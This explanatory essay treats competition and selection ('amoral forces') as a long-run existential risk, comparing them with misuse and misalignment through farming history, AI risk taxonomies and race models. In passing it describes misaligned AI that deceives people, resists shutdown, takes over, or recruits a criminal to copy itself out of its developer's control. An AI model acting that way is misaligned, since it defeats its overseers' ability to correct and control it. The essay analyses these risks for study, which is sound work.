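# Amoral forces as a threat to the long-run future, compared with misuse and misalignment

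## How large changes can happen without anyone choosing them

An amoral force is a process, such as competition or selection, that shapes outcomes without aiming at good or bad ones. Some philosophers and economists worry that such forces could determine humanity's long-run future, and make it a bad one, even if nobody intends harm. They compare this danger with the better-known dangers of people deliberately using powerful technology to cause harm and AI systems pursuing the wrong goals. A historical model for this argument is the spread of farming, which began about 12,000 years ago and left nearly everyone on Earth living off crops and herds.

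### How farmers displaced foragers

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Guive Assadi explains how farming replaced foraging. Farming yields more food than foraging on the same land, so it supports more people. When growing populations brought farmers and foragers into conflict over land, the farmers tended to win because they outnumbered the foragers. The foragers then moved away, died or took up farming. Thousands of years of these local conflicts produced a farming world, though nobody had to want that outcome at any step. Nobody could have prevented it either, because no Stone Age people had the means to agree on a policy with the rest of humanity.

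The first farmers probably got no more food per hour of work than the foragers they replaced, and perhaps considerably less, so higher productivity probably doesn't explain why farming spread. This finding comes from the economist Samuel Bowles (2011), in *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive*. He estimated calories per hour of work from records of foragers and of farmers with hand tools, and adjusted for factors that a simple comparison of harvests leaves out. Husking and grinding could take half or more of a farmer's working time, and about a tenth of stored cereal spoiled. Farmers also waited months for their food and depended on a few crops, so a bad season hurt them more. Bowles estimated that this risk was equivalent to losing 8% of a farmer's average return, against 2% for a forager. Most of the known biases in his data make farming look more productive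 than it was, because recent farmers have metal tools and improved crops while recent foragers live on poor land.

*Spread of the cycles*, a 2024 paper on feedbacks in human history, offers one explanation for why people began planting. Where people are few, foraging gives a better return than farming. As they fill the land, each extra hour of foraging brings in less, while an early farmer with land to spare gets a fairly steady return, so in the paper's account a little planting alongside foraging becomes worthwhile at some density. People in different parts of the world took up planting independently at least six to ten times, and some later went back to foraging. The choice was therefore sensible and reversible for a single group. Bowles separately explains the success of farming groups by their population growth and military strength. A band that returned to foraging beside a dense farming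 population would have had little protection from either.

### What the skeletons show

Jared Diamond, the geographer and popular historian, called the adoption of farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi replies that it was not a mistake, because no one chose it. To judge whether early farmers really lived worse, archaeologists look for three main signs of hardship in childhood: defects in tooth enamel, stunted growth and porous patches in the bones of the skull. Doctors rarely record the skull lesions in living patients, so there was some doubt about what they meant. *Childhood skeletal lesions common in prehistory are present in living forager-farmers* reports that the lesions occur in a living population and predict adult markers of immune function.

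Work in the 1980s linked farming to shorter adults and more bone disease. Later studies have mostly confirmed the pattern, with some exceptions, according to the review *Evolution of Lactase Persistence*, which attributes it to a narrower diet, a greater risk of famine and the infections of settled life. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* adds that foragers spread their efforts over several food webs, whereas farmers relied increasingly on one, and that the labour of protecting crops and animals drew farmers into a "labour trap". *Contemporary small-scale subsistence populations offer unique insights into human musculoskeletal health* notes a similar pattern in work today among the Agta of the Philippines, for whom more time spent farming is associated with less sedentary leisure.

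Height is largely inherited, however. If farming arrived with a new population, shorter skeletons might reflect different ancestry rather than hunger or disease. Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues (2022), in *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation*, tried to separate the two using the bones and DNA of 167 prehistoric Europeans. They predicted each person's height from genetic variants and compared it with the height estimated from the bones. Relative to earlier foragers, people of the Neolithic, the period of the first farmers, were on average 3.82 cm shorter than expected from their genes. Heights then recovered through the Copper, Bronze and Iron Ages.

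That is much less than the gap of roughly 10 cm that earlier studies had reported for Western Europe and the Eastern Mediterranean. It is also uncertain, because the shortfall shrank to 2.82 cm (p = 0.12) when the team allowed for ancestry across the whole genome. If there were no real effect, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about one time in eight. The genetic prediction was also weak. Marciniak and colleagues found that it accounted for only about 4% of the variation in height in the preprint's slightly smaller sample.

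Stock, Pomeroy and colleagues (2023) argue in *Long-term trends in human body size track regional variation in subsistence transitions* that the usual story of declining health ignores differences in how farming arrived. It developed slowly where people first domesticated plants and animals, but arrived abruptly where farmers migrated in. The study compared 3,507 skeletons from 366 sites, according to Western University's *Milk consumption increased ancient human body size, finds study* (2023), and linked later increases in body size in some regions to the spread of the ability to digest milk in adulthood. *Dairying and the evolution and consequences of lactase persistence in humans* reports from the same research that bodies in many regions had begun to shrink before anyone there farmed, so farming cannot explain all of the decline. Where farming did harm health, the effects could last.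 In *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016) examined 407 skeletons from Central and Southeast Europe and described impaired growth followed by some 6,000 years of gradual recovery. Overall, the evidence indicates that many early farmers grew up less healthy than foragers, but the difference varied considerably from place to place and was probably smaller than the older figures suggest.

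### What the DNA shows

The genetic evidence concerns a different step, which is how farming spread from one place to the next. Foragers might have learned it from their neighbours (cultural diffusion), or farmers might have moved in and multiplied (demic diffusion). Dated sites show farming crossing Europe at about one kilometre a year, but LaPolice, Williams and Huber (2025), in *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating*, found that this speed could not show which had happened, because realistic rates of learning barely changed it in their simulations.

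Ancestry can show whether farming spread through learning or migration. If many foragers had learned to farm, their descendants would have made up a large part of the farming population. LaPolice and colleagues simulated individuals who moved, had children, competed for resources and sometimes learned farming from those around them, and then looked for the settings that matched the ancestry of 618 Neolithic Europeans. In those settings, fewer than one farmer in a thousand converted a forager to farming in a given year, and the two groups hardly ever had children together. In *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers*, Tsoupas, Reyna-Blanco and colleagues (2025) studied 67 prehistoric individuals and likewise traced the start of Europe's transition to farming to migrants from Anatolia and the Aegean, who mixed more with hunter-gatherers after the first expansion.

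In Europe, then, adoption, one of Assadi's three fates, was uncommon. Few foragers there chose to take up farming; the farming population grew and theirs did not. This fits the idea of an unchosen change even better than the older picture of imitation did, but it does not confirm every step. DNA shows who left descendants but not why others left so few, so the claim that farmers won fights over land has less direct support than the claim that they outnumbered their rivals. In Anatolia, by contrast, local hunter-gatherers took up farming themselves. In an interview with Hear This Idea, *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi concedes that no memoirs survive to tell us what people at the time wanted, and he claims only that his account is a plausible big picture.

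### Competition, collective action and selection

Competition here means rivalry for something limited, such as land, customers or military advantage, in which those who do worse decline or disappear. Much of it is harmless or useful, and a society may set it up on purpose and keep it within rules, as with elections and markets. In the farming case, nobody designed the competition or set rules for it.

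Competition can go wrong through a collective action problem, in which each party's best choice leads to a result that all of them like less than an available alternative. Suppose that two neighbouring bands both prefer foraging. If only one farms, it will grow and can take the other's land. Each band therefore has reason to farm whatever the other does, either to gain that advantage or to protect itself, and both end up farming though neither wanted to. A binding agreement to keep foraging would suit them both, but they have no way to enforce one. Assadi's modern example is nuclear disarmament, where each state might prefer a world without the weapons but still refuse to be the one that gives them up.

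The bands in this example understand their position and respond to it, but selection requires no understanding. Selection is change in a population because some variants last or multiply more than others. The biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for it: individuals must differ, they must pass on their characteristics, and different variants must multiply at different rates. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) applies these conditions well beyond biology. Early farmers and foragers met all three, because they lived differently, children mostly took up their parents' way of life, and farming groups grew faster. Farming would therefore have become more common even if no forager had envied or feared farmers.

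Natural selection does not require genes. Firms differ in how they operate, carry their routines from year to year and copy them into new branches, and the profitable ones expand while others close. Customs can spread in the same way. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) mentions the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that opposes birth control and whose women have nine children on average. Such a custom gains followers even if it persuades no outsiders. Hendrycks and colleagues give a software example, the algorithms that choose what to show people on streaming and social media services. Companies keep and refine the versions that hold attention and drop the rest, so the algorithms in use become more addictive over time, even if no engineer intended this. In each case, the traits that spread best become common, whether or not they are good for anyone.

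### When an unchosen change would be a catastrophe

Farming made many lives harder, but it did not permanently limit humanity's future. People's physical health recovered over the millennia, and the industrial revolution later transformed farming societies. Writers who worry about amoral forces are concerned with something worse, which they call existential catastrophe. Bostrom's 2003 definition, which Assadi quotes, covers any outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

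Extinction satisfies the first half of the definition, but a civilisation can satisfy the second half while it survives, grows rich and keeps inventing things, because the comparison is with what it could have become. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore count a permanent dystopia as an existential catastrophe, and Bostrom imagines a technologically brilliant society with no conscious being left to enjoy the results. The loss must be both permanent and drastic, so a bad century from which people recover would not qualify, and neither would a future slightly worse than the best possible one.

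People in this debate compare amoral forces with two other routes to such an outcome, misuse and misalignment. Misuse is harm caused by a person or group that deliberately uses a technology to do damage or seize power. A small-scale example is the 1995 Tokyo subway attack, in which members of the cult Aum Shinrikyo released poison and killed 13 people. Misalignment is when an AI system pursues goals its makers or users did not intend. A capable enough system might deceive people or resist being switched off to achieve those goals.

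The usual reason for giving weight to outcomes so far away is the number of lives at stake. If civilisation lasts for millions of years, or spreads beyond Earth, then almost everyone who will ever live has yet to be born, and a permanent loss would affect all of them. Those who accept this argument consider a small change in the chance of permanent loss more important than many large but temporary harms. An obvious difficulty is that no one today can foresee what an action will mean in a million years. Assadi grants this and leaves open whether people will ever know enough to choose their future, even if they learn to coordinate well enough to do so.

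### Where the worry came from

The idea predates the current concern about AI. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson considered a race to colonise space, in which settlers who spend resources on anything except further expansion gradually lose out to settlers who do not. Bostrom's 2004 paper extended the point to evolution in general. He criticised what he called the Panglossian view, the belief that evolution will keep leading somewhere good because it has so far produced minds, culture and knowledge, and he described futures that end "not with a bang but a whimper" as competition removes the things people value. Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) brought the idea to a wider audience. It lists many competitive traps, in which everyone gives up something they care about to avoid falling behind. Examples include arms races and fish farms whose owners stop filtering their waste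 and pollute the lake they share. Allan Dafoe, writing in 2020 on the governance of AI, called the long-run danger value erosion. Assadi then introduced the term evolutionary future and asked which conditions could prevent one, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith has asked whether agents with good values can compete successfully with rivals that care only about growth.

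## What makes a force amoral, and how this differs from misuse and misalignment

These writers use different terms for what worries them, and "amoral force" is a looser description that covers them all. An amoral force shapes outcomes without aiming at good or bad ones, and it acts on people, firms, states or AI systems with aims of their own, affecting which of them prosper. The second part of this definition is needed because asteroids and volcanoes also meet the first. In a July 2025 talk called "Can goodness compete?", Carlsmith gave the example of two rocks that collide, leaving only the bigger one. He doubted that this was competition, because neither rock is anything like an agent. He also left out contests decided by luck, and he was most interested in competition where winning brings more power and so makes the next win easier.

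### Evolutionary futures and value erosion

Assadi defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition between actors takes the world "in a direction that almost no one would have chosen". He compares it with the world the dominant actors would have produced if they could have steered events before the competition began. The difference must be large and lasting, but the result need not be bad.

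A compromise that leaves everyone partly dissatisfied still counts as a chosen future if it lies within the parties' "bargaining range", the set of outcomes they could have agreed on. If one state wants to settle the whole solar system, another wants to leave it untouched, and they agree to settle half, they have chosen that outcome even though it is neither's first choice. Assadi also excludes from amoral forces any competition that someone set up for a purpose, so a civilisation with markets and elections could still be choosing its future.

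Assadi uses the term "evolutionary futures" only for uncontrolled competition that continues if humanity escapes extinction in the near term. This restriction answers the objection that the definition covers almost everything. Without it, most routes to extinction might seem to be evolutionary futures, because collective action problems hamper nuclear disarmament and also protection against pandemics, climate change and even asteroids, since each country benefits from protection that others pay for.

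In the Hear This Idea interview, Assadi said that he means choice beforehand, because whoever lives in the future will probably find their way of life reasonable. Digital workers that had evolved to love their work might be quite content, even if nobody before them would have wanted a world of such workers. He also discussed the possibility that farming was the better life, in which case competition produced something that people would have picked anyway. Assadi said that he cares mainly about whether anyone was able to choose, but by the wording of his definition, such a result would not be an evolutionary future.

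The term "value erosion" also implies that something valuable is lost. Dafoe's handbook chapter *AI Governance*, written in 2022, begins with developers racing to build advanced AI, who may cut corners on safety to stay ahead. He then argues more generally that people in a high-stakes contest come under pressure to give up anything valuable that they can trade for better performance. His present-day examples include privacy, sustainability and relative equality. He also cites Mark Zuckerberg, who prepared talking points for Congress warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Dafoe fears that competition could eventually spread types of organisation, countries or autonomous AI systems that lock in undesirable values, moving the future towards "what is most adaptive" and away from what is good.

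Value erosion is a loss by definition, so identifying it requires some view of what is valuable. An evolutionary future, by contrast, might turn out to be an improvement. In Dafoe's examples the loss can be of any size, and some losses, such as less privacy online, are not existential catastrophes. Assadi uses the term for losses large and lasting enough to be existential catastrophes, which is the sense that matters for the long-run future. Dafoe's mechanism also requires a trade-off between what is valuable and what helps a competitor succeed. If buyers will pay more for a safer car, competition can make cars safer.

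### Why these forces are only relatively amoral

Competition works through people with motives, but the pressure it creates is amoral because it exists whatever those motives are. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) quotes Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who thought the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and it found itself at an operational disadvantage. Wanting to defend one's country is a respectable motive, but if every government reasons this way, one government that breaks ranks can lead all of them to build the weapons. Other participants may be greedy or cruel, and competition may reward them too.

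Competition also often favours what is good. Dafoe considers the objection that technology and competition have made human life better over time, so there is little reason to expect them to make it worse. He replies that after the industrial revolution machines made human labour more productive, and later economies depended on educated, free workers, so a state that wanted wealth and power had reason to educate its people and keep their support. That reason could disappear if AI replaces most human labour and governments no longer need their citizens. Assadi similarly accepts that evolutionary processes produced much of what is good in the world. He argues only that competitive success and moral worth are different properties, so it would be strange to assume they always go together.

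### How existing classifications treat these forces

In the Hear This Idea interview, Assadi described three familiar reasons the future could be bad. There might be no powerful agents left to make it good, as after human extinction. A powerful human civilisation might pursue bad goals, either under a lasting dictatorship or because a democracy voted for something bad. Or powerful non-human agents, such as AI systems, might take over and make the future bad. "Bad" here includes futures that are merely mediocre compared with the best available. Assadi thinks this list leaves out changes that no one chose. History contains many such changes, but no human extinction or takeover by non-human agents.

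Zwetsloot and Dafoe noticed a similar gap in AI policy. By 2019 it was common to divide the risks of AI into misuse and accidents, meaning harm from systems that behave in unintended ways. They objected that both categories focus on the last step before the harm, such as a person misusing the system or a fault making it fail. They proposed adding a structural perspective on how technology changes people's incentives and how those incentives affect the technology in turn.

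Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. Its interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent interpretation, this helped turn largely defensive decisions into a general war, though historians still debate how much the railways mattered. The railways worked as intended and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe saw a possible parallel in AI that could track missiles and submarines well enough to threaten a country's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A government that feared losing its weapons might strike first in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting.

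*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, later divided the risks of severe harm from artificial general intelligence into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. The paper covers AI that is at least as good as the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. Misuse occurs when a user instructs a system to cause harm against the developer's wishes. Misalignment occurs when the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend, though the paper interprets "knowingly" very broadly. A mistake occurs when the system causes harm it did not foresee, as when an AI running a power grid overloads a line without realising that it needs maintenance. Structural risks come from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems, where changing one person's behaviour, or one system's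 alignment or safety controls, would not have prevented the harm.

The paper concentrates on misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues leave out mistakes because ordinary testing and engineering should greatly reduce them. They leave out structural risks because each often needs its own remedy, which may be a new norm or institution, so an AI developer can do little alone. They add that alignment research could still help, since governments could regulate AI more precisely if developers knew how to train systems to meet any specification. Structural risks are therefore set aside because of what an AI company can do about them, not because of their size. Dafoe, a co-author, had helped to introduce the structural perspective.

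More recent classifications have a comparable category. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) sorts risks by who or what is mainly responsible, and defines systemic risks as threats that "no single actor intended". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* instead defines its systemic category by the widespread use of AI across society and the economy, which may cause harm with or without competition.

| Classification | People use AI to do harm | AI systems go wrong | Harm comes from the wider setting |
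|---|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Misuse | Accidents | Structure |
| Shah and colleagues | Misuse | Misalignment, mistakes | Structural risks |
| *The AI Risk Spectrum* | Misuse | Misalignment | Systemic risks |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Misuse | Malfunctions | Systemic risks |

None of these categories matches amoral forces exactly. They concern only AI, and the last column includes harms that have little to do with rivalry. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of experts, lists "competitive dynamics" separately, but defines it as a race that makes developers or states more likely to release unsafe and error-prone systems. That definition would not cover a world where AI worked perfectly but people slowly gave up everything worth having. There is also little direct evidence so far. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) describes the structural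 risks of AI agents (systems that act with some independence) as mostly theoretical and not yet realised.

### A test for amoral forces

Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish structural risks from misuse and accidents by asking what would happen if one agent behaved differently. A less malicious user or a more careful engineer might prevent a misuse or an accident, but changing one agent's behavior would leave many structural risks much the same. They compare structural risk to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set off the slide.

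An amoral force is at work if the outcome would persist even if every actor were replaced by a decent one facing the same incentives. Otherwise, the outcome depended on somebody's bad character or goals. This test is stricter than changing a single agent, which can't rule out malice. If a hundred criminals were each trying to release a virus, reforming one of them would barely help, but the danger would still come from malice.

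A decent actor in this test wishes nobody harm and keeps promises, but puts their own family, company or country first and cannot be sure what others will do. The standard is no higher than this because people who cared equally about everyone and trusted each other completely would solve most collective action problems. If ruthless competitors keep appearing and doing better, a population of decent actors will not stay decent, so an outcome that disappears at first may return.

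Factory farming is a mixed case. Farmers confine animals closely because it makes meat, eggs and milk cheaper, and few of them want the animals to suffer. A kind farmer who gave each animal more space would have higher costs and might lose customers to a neighbour who did not. Replacing only the farmers with kinder people would therefore change little. Replacing shoppers and legislators as well might change a great deal, because shoppers could pay more and legislators could impose one standard on every farm. Whether the replacements would do so depends on whether a decent person must care about animals. Assadi's definition refers to what the dominant actors would have chosen, and many people with power over factory farming accept it because it makes food cheap. By that standard it looks partly chosen, although the animals had no say. Conditions are so harsh partly because farms compete, and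 governments have not done more to improve them partly because of indifference.

An arms race that ends in war is a better example of an amoral force. Two decent leaders who both preferred small arsenals might still build large ones because each feared what the other might do. But if the war began because one ruler wanted to conquer a neighbour, replacing that ruler might have prevented it, so it would be closer to misuse. Under Assadi's restriction, a war that killed everyone would not be an evolutionary future, even if an amoral force caused it.

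If an AI system takes over because its makers were in too much of a hurry to check its goals, the immediate cause is misalignment, but competition may explain the hurry. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe a smaller example, an Uber self-driving car that killed someone in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators then found that it had detected the victim in time for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. Better engineers might have left the brake on, but they would have faced the same pressure. Decent AI developers facing similar competition might also release a dangerous system too early. A cheap and reliable method of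 alignment could prevent the takeover even if the race continued, and an agreement to slow down could give developers time to find one.

A dictator who wins by ruthlessness may be partly a product of selection, and not just an example of misuse. A decent person in the same office would govern differently, but if struggles for power regularly reward whoever is most willing to lie and kill, that person would soon lose to someone worse. The strength of this advantage is uncertain. Carlsmith notes that the good side usually wins in fiction, and that the modern success of liberal societies covers only about a hundred years. Shah and colleagues' definition of misuse, part of DeepMind's scheme, does not cover a ruler who builds an AI system himself and uses it to seize power, because he does not act against the developer's wishes.

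The last case is a bad future that everyone sincerely wanted. If people wanted it from the beginning, their bad values or poor judgement explain the result without an amoral force, as in Assadi's example of a democracy that votes for something bad. But competition may have shaped what they wanted, by favouring people who liked such a world over many generations. In that case, their ancestors might have rejected it, and it could still be an evolutionary future.

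### Where the categories overlap

Most of these cases have more than one cause. Shah and colleagues say that their four areas can overlap and are not exhaustive. Their example of overlap is a misaligned AI system that recruits a criminal to help it copy itself out of its developer's control. *The AI Risk Spectrum* cites an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which do not fit into a single category. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* warns that the "structural" category will have vague boundaries if it refers to risks where structural causes are especially important.

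Negligence is particularly hard to place. In the discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one commenter puts it between accidents and misuse, because a negligent company intends no harm but could have prevented it. Rohin Shah, the lead author of the DeepMind paper, comments that people call the Boeing 737 MAX disasters accidents and still blame Boeing. He takes "structural" to suggest that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. The replacement test does not settle who is to blame. Others would have felt the same pressure as the Uber engineers, but the engineers still chose to turn off the brake.

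Reducing one danger can also increase another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment methods plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely, because an AI system that does what its users want will also do what users with bad aims want.

### Competition that wastes and competition that favours the wrong values

Carlsmith thinks that people who worry about competition often confuse two problems, and that Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* does not separate them well enough. One is negative-sum competition, which leaves every participant worse off than some available alternative would. In Carlsmith's example, parties racing to colonise the universe each burn enormous resources to arrive first, although all of them would prefer to go more slowly. None of them benefits from the waste, even if their plans for the galaxies are completely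 different.

Competition can also put good values at a disadvantage without wasting anything. Suppose that one group refuses to deceive or exploit anyone, while its rival is willing to do both. If deception and exploitation work, the rival will gain power at the group's expense. The outcome is bad, but not worse for everyone, because the rival gets what it wanted. Carlsmith describes this as a failure of the strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that agents with good values can copy any rival's strategy and so suffer no inherent disadvantage. The first group cannot copy its rival without giving up part of what makes its values good.

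Coordination is a natural answer to negative-sum competition because everyone gains from a successful agreement. The parties need to foresee the waste and make credible commitments. Carlsmith admits this is hard, but he hopes better technology will help and is optimistic about avoiding many of these losses.

An unscrupulous rival that is winning has much less reason to bargain. A deal might spare both sides the damage of fighting, but its terms would probably favor the rival. In the extreme case, the rival values growth and consumption for their own sake, and Carlsmith compares cooperating with it to cooperating with a leopard. The usual alternative is to stop such agents from arising or becoming powerful. That could require a lot of central control, which Carlsmith finds frightening in itself.

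The two problems also give different results under the replacement test. Decent actors can fall into negative-sum competition immediately, because fear and uncertainty are enough to start it. If the problem is that competition favours bad values, replacing everyone with decent actors solves it until a new unscrupulous rival appears. Assadi's term fits this second problem less neatly, because the winner would have chosen a future in which it wins. That future is evolutionary only if the winner, or others who shared its aims, had little power at the beginning.

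Solving alignment would not necessarily remove the disadvantage of having good goals. Carlsmith distinguishes this disadvantage from the difficulty of giving an AI system good goals. Such goals may be hard to specify because, for example, clicks are easier to measure than goodness, and technical research might overcome that difficulty. But an honest owner whose AI system refuses to lie may still have to compete with a dishonest owner whose system lies. The honest owner may lose even though neither system is misaligned, since each does what its owner intends.

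## Races that leave every competitor worse off

Suppose two firms are developing the same risky technology, and each can be careful or fast. If both are careful, each earns 3. If both are fast, they take on more risk without getting ahead of each other, and each earns 1. If only one is fast, it captures the market and earns 4, while its careful rival earns nothing.

| One firm's earnings | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
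|---|---|---|
| The firm is careful | 3 | 0 |
| The firm is fast | 4 | 1 |

A firm earns 1 more by being fast than by being careful, whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore go fast and earn 1 each, although they would have earned 3 each if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust alone doesn't solve it, because a firm that is certain its rival will be careful still earns more by being fast.

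### When repetition makes care stable

Firms usually compete more than once, so a firm can punish a rival that cheats. Suppose each firm is careful until the other goes fast, and then goes fast forever. A firm that cheats gains 1 now (4 instead of 3) but loses 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3). Let δ be the weight it gives the next round relative to the present one, with δ² for the round after that, and so on. The later losses then add up to 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2δ/(1 − δ). A firm has no reason to cheat if this sum is at least 1, which is true when δ is at least one third. The threat is believable because going fast is the best response to a fast rival.

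This result holds only if the firms are patient enough and expect the contest to continue, since a firm gives little weight to a round that may never happen. They must also notice cheating quickly. If cheating stays hidden for two rounds, the cheat gains twice before any punishment, and the weight a firm must give the next round rises from 0.33 to about 0.58. If it stays hidden for five rounds, the required weight is about 0.80. Finally, one round of cheating must not decide the contest. If a firm could win the whole market permanently by going fast once, there would be no later round in which to punish it. Even when all these conditions hold, care is not guaranteed, because two firms that expect each other to be fast will both stay fast.

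The payoffs are open to dispute. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects a similar table for artificial general intelligence, arguing that racing increases several risks, that people may overestimate the gains, and that one side's racing makes its opponents more likely to race. If the danger reduced the lone fast firm's earnings from 4 to 2, for example, being careful would be the best response to a careful rival, though being fast would remain the best response to a fast one. Each firm would then want to match the other, and reassurance could be enough to keep both careful.

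Executives' statements about pausing don't reveal which situation they are in. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, in which an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Firms in both versions of the example would prefer a general pause to a general race, but only firms in one version would keep to the pause once their rivals had stopped.

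### Alexander's general claim

In *Meditations on Moloch*, named after an ancient god to whom worshippers sacrificed children, Alexander uses examples of competitive traps to argue that if a competitor can gain an advantage by giving up something everyone values, such as leisure, honesty or safety, one of them eventually will. The others must then follow or lose their place. Once they have all given it up, nobody is ahead and the thing they valued is gone.

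His fish-farming story shows why the problem gets worse with many competitors. A thousand farms share a lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's unfiltered waste costs every farm $1 a month, and a filter costs $300 a month to run. If everyone filters, each farm earns $700. A farmer who turns off his filter saves $300 and bears only a thousandth of the damage he causes, so he earns $999 while the others drop to $699. If every farm stops filtering, they all earn nothing.

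Alexander lists four things that keep competitors from making every such sacrifice: spare resources, physical limits, competition to give people what they want, and coordination. He worries that technology will weaken these restraints.

Alexander argues from examples, and in most of them competition left everyone worse off. But competitors have sometimes resisted this pressure. Scientists compete for striking results, which rewards careless statistics, but many have cooperated to expose weak findings and raise standards. Alexander's claim is therefore more convincing as a description of the pressure than as a prediction that competitors will always give in to it.

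### Burning the cosmic commons

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) describes a much more extreme race. Hanson asked how colonists would behave at the frontier of a civilisation that had been spreading between the stars for a very long time, partly to explain why astronomers see no sign of aliens. He assumed that colonists have varied or changeable values, that distant colonies govern themselves, and that the expansion has lasted long enough for selection to determine who is at the front. He also assumed that nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star system, so it goes to whoever lands first.

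In Hanson's model, a ship lands at a star and founds a colony, which grows for a time and then launches more ships. The expected number of ships that reach the next destination is

G = R / (C × A)

where R is the colony's resources after it has paid for a launch site, C is the cost of each ship, and A is the number of ships that must set out for one to survive the journey. A colony that waits longer has more resources. Faster or tougher ships cost more, and longer journeys destroy more of them. The colonists choose how long to wait, how far to travel and what kind of ship to build.

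Suppose each colony at the very front sends out enough ships for two to survive. Its descendants are multiplying, so they could give up some of that growth to launch a little earlier or aim for a more distant star, and they would pull ahead of everyone who did not. Their descendants would become the new front and have the same opportunity. The process stops only when G equals 1, so that on average one ship from each colony survives. If a star has enough resources to build a million ships, the colonists at the front travel so far and so fast that they lose all but one of them.

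Hanson's assumption that nobody can reserve an empty star explains the waste in Carlsmith's example of a race to colonise the universe. A group that saves its resources will arrive to find the stars already taken, so every group spends resources it would rather keep. If each group could enforce a claim to a share of the stars, all of them could travel slowly.

However, Hanson's frontier colonists may not regret the waste, because selection eventually fills the front with colonists who mainly value staying there. Earlier settlers with other plans would regret it, as would anyone whom the race has forced to abandon such plans. Hanson's model therefore describes both a wasteful race and a change in the values of those taking part.

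The expansion doesn't waste every resource either. Hanson compares it to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling but leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Colonists at the front have no use for resources that cannot support rapid growth. Colonists who fall behind might use them, but if they keep their ancestors' preferences, they will hurry after the front instead of building a lasting civilisation. Hanson acknowledges that he has not modelled coordination between colonies, or possible later, slower waves of settlers with different preferences.

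In an email exchange with Wei Dai in March 1998, Hanson argued that colonists would find it difficult to create and police property rights. The front already moves at the fastest sustainable speed, so the resources needed to catch settlers who slip ahead rise roughly exponentially with the size of their lead. *Space races* points out that his argument also relies on short journeys, which give selection many generations to act. If colonists crossed great distances in a few jumps, selection would have fewer opportunities to change them. A civilisation that agreed on its plans before setting out might then keep to them, though Hanson's argument would still be a reason to agree early.

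### Models of an AI race

Economists and philosophers have built similar models of a race to develop powerful AI. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, assume that several teams compete to build the first such system. Each team has a randomly assigned capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose safety level s, its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

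A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that none of the n teams knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the benefit is εse/μ. The cost is the extra risk of disaster if the team would have won anyway, which is ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the two are equal, which gives

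s = μ / (e × n)

or full safety if the formula gives more than 1. When capability matters less, enmity is greater or there are more teams, they take more risk. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ set to 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
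|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The race can leave every team worse off. With two teams, enmity of 1 and no information, each team has a 50% chance of winning and the winner has a 50% chance of success, so each team's expected payoff is 0.25. If both had chosen full safety, it would have been 0.5.

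Information increases the danger because a team that knows it is weak, or knows that a rival is close behind, has more reason to take risks. Adding teams usually increases the danger too, except when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams in the race.

Some of these results follow directly from the assumptions. In this model, safety work always slows a team down, so it can never help the team win. The race also happens only once, so no team can punish another for cutting corners.

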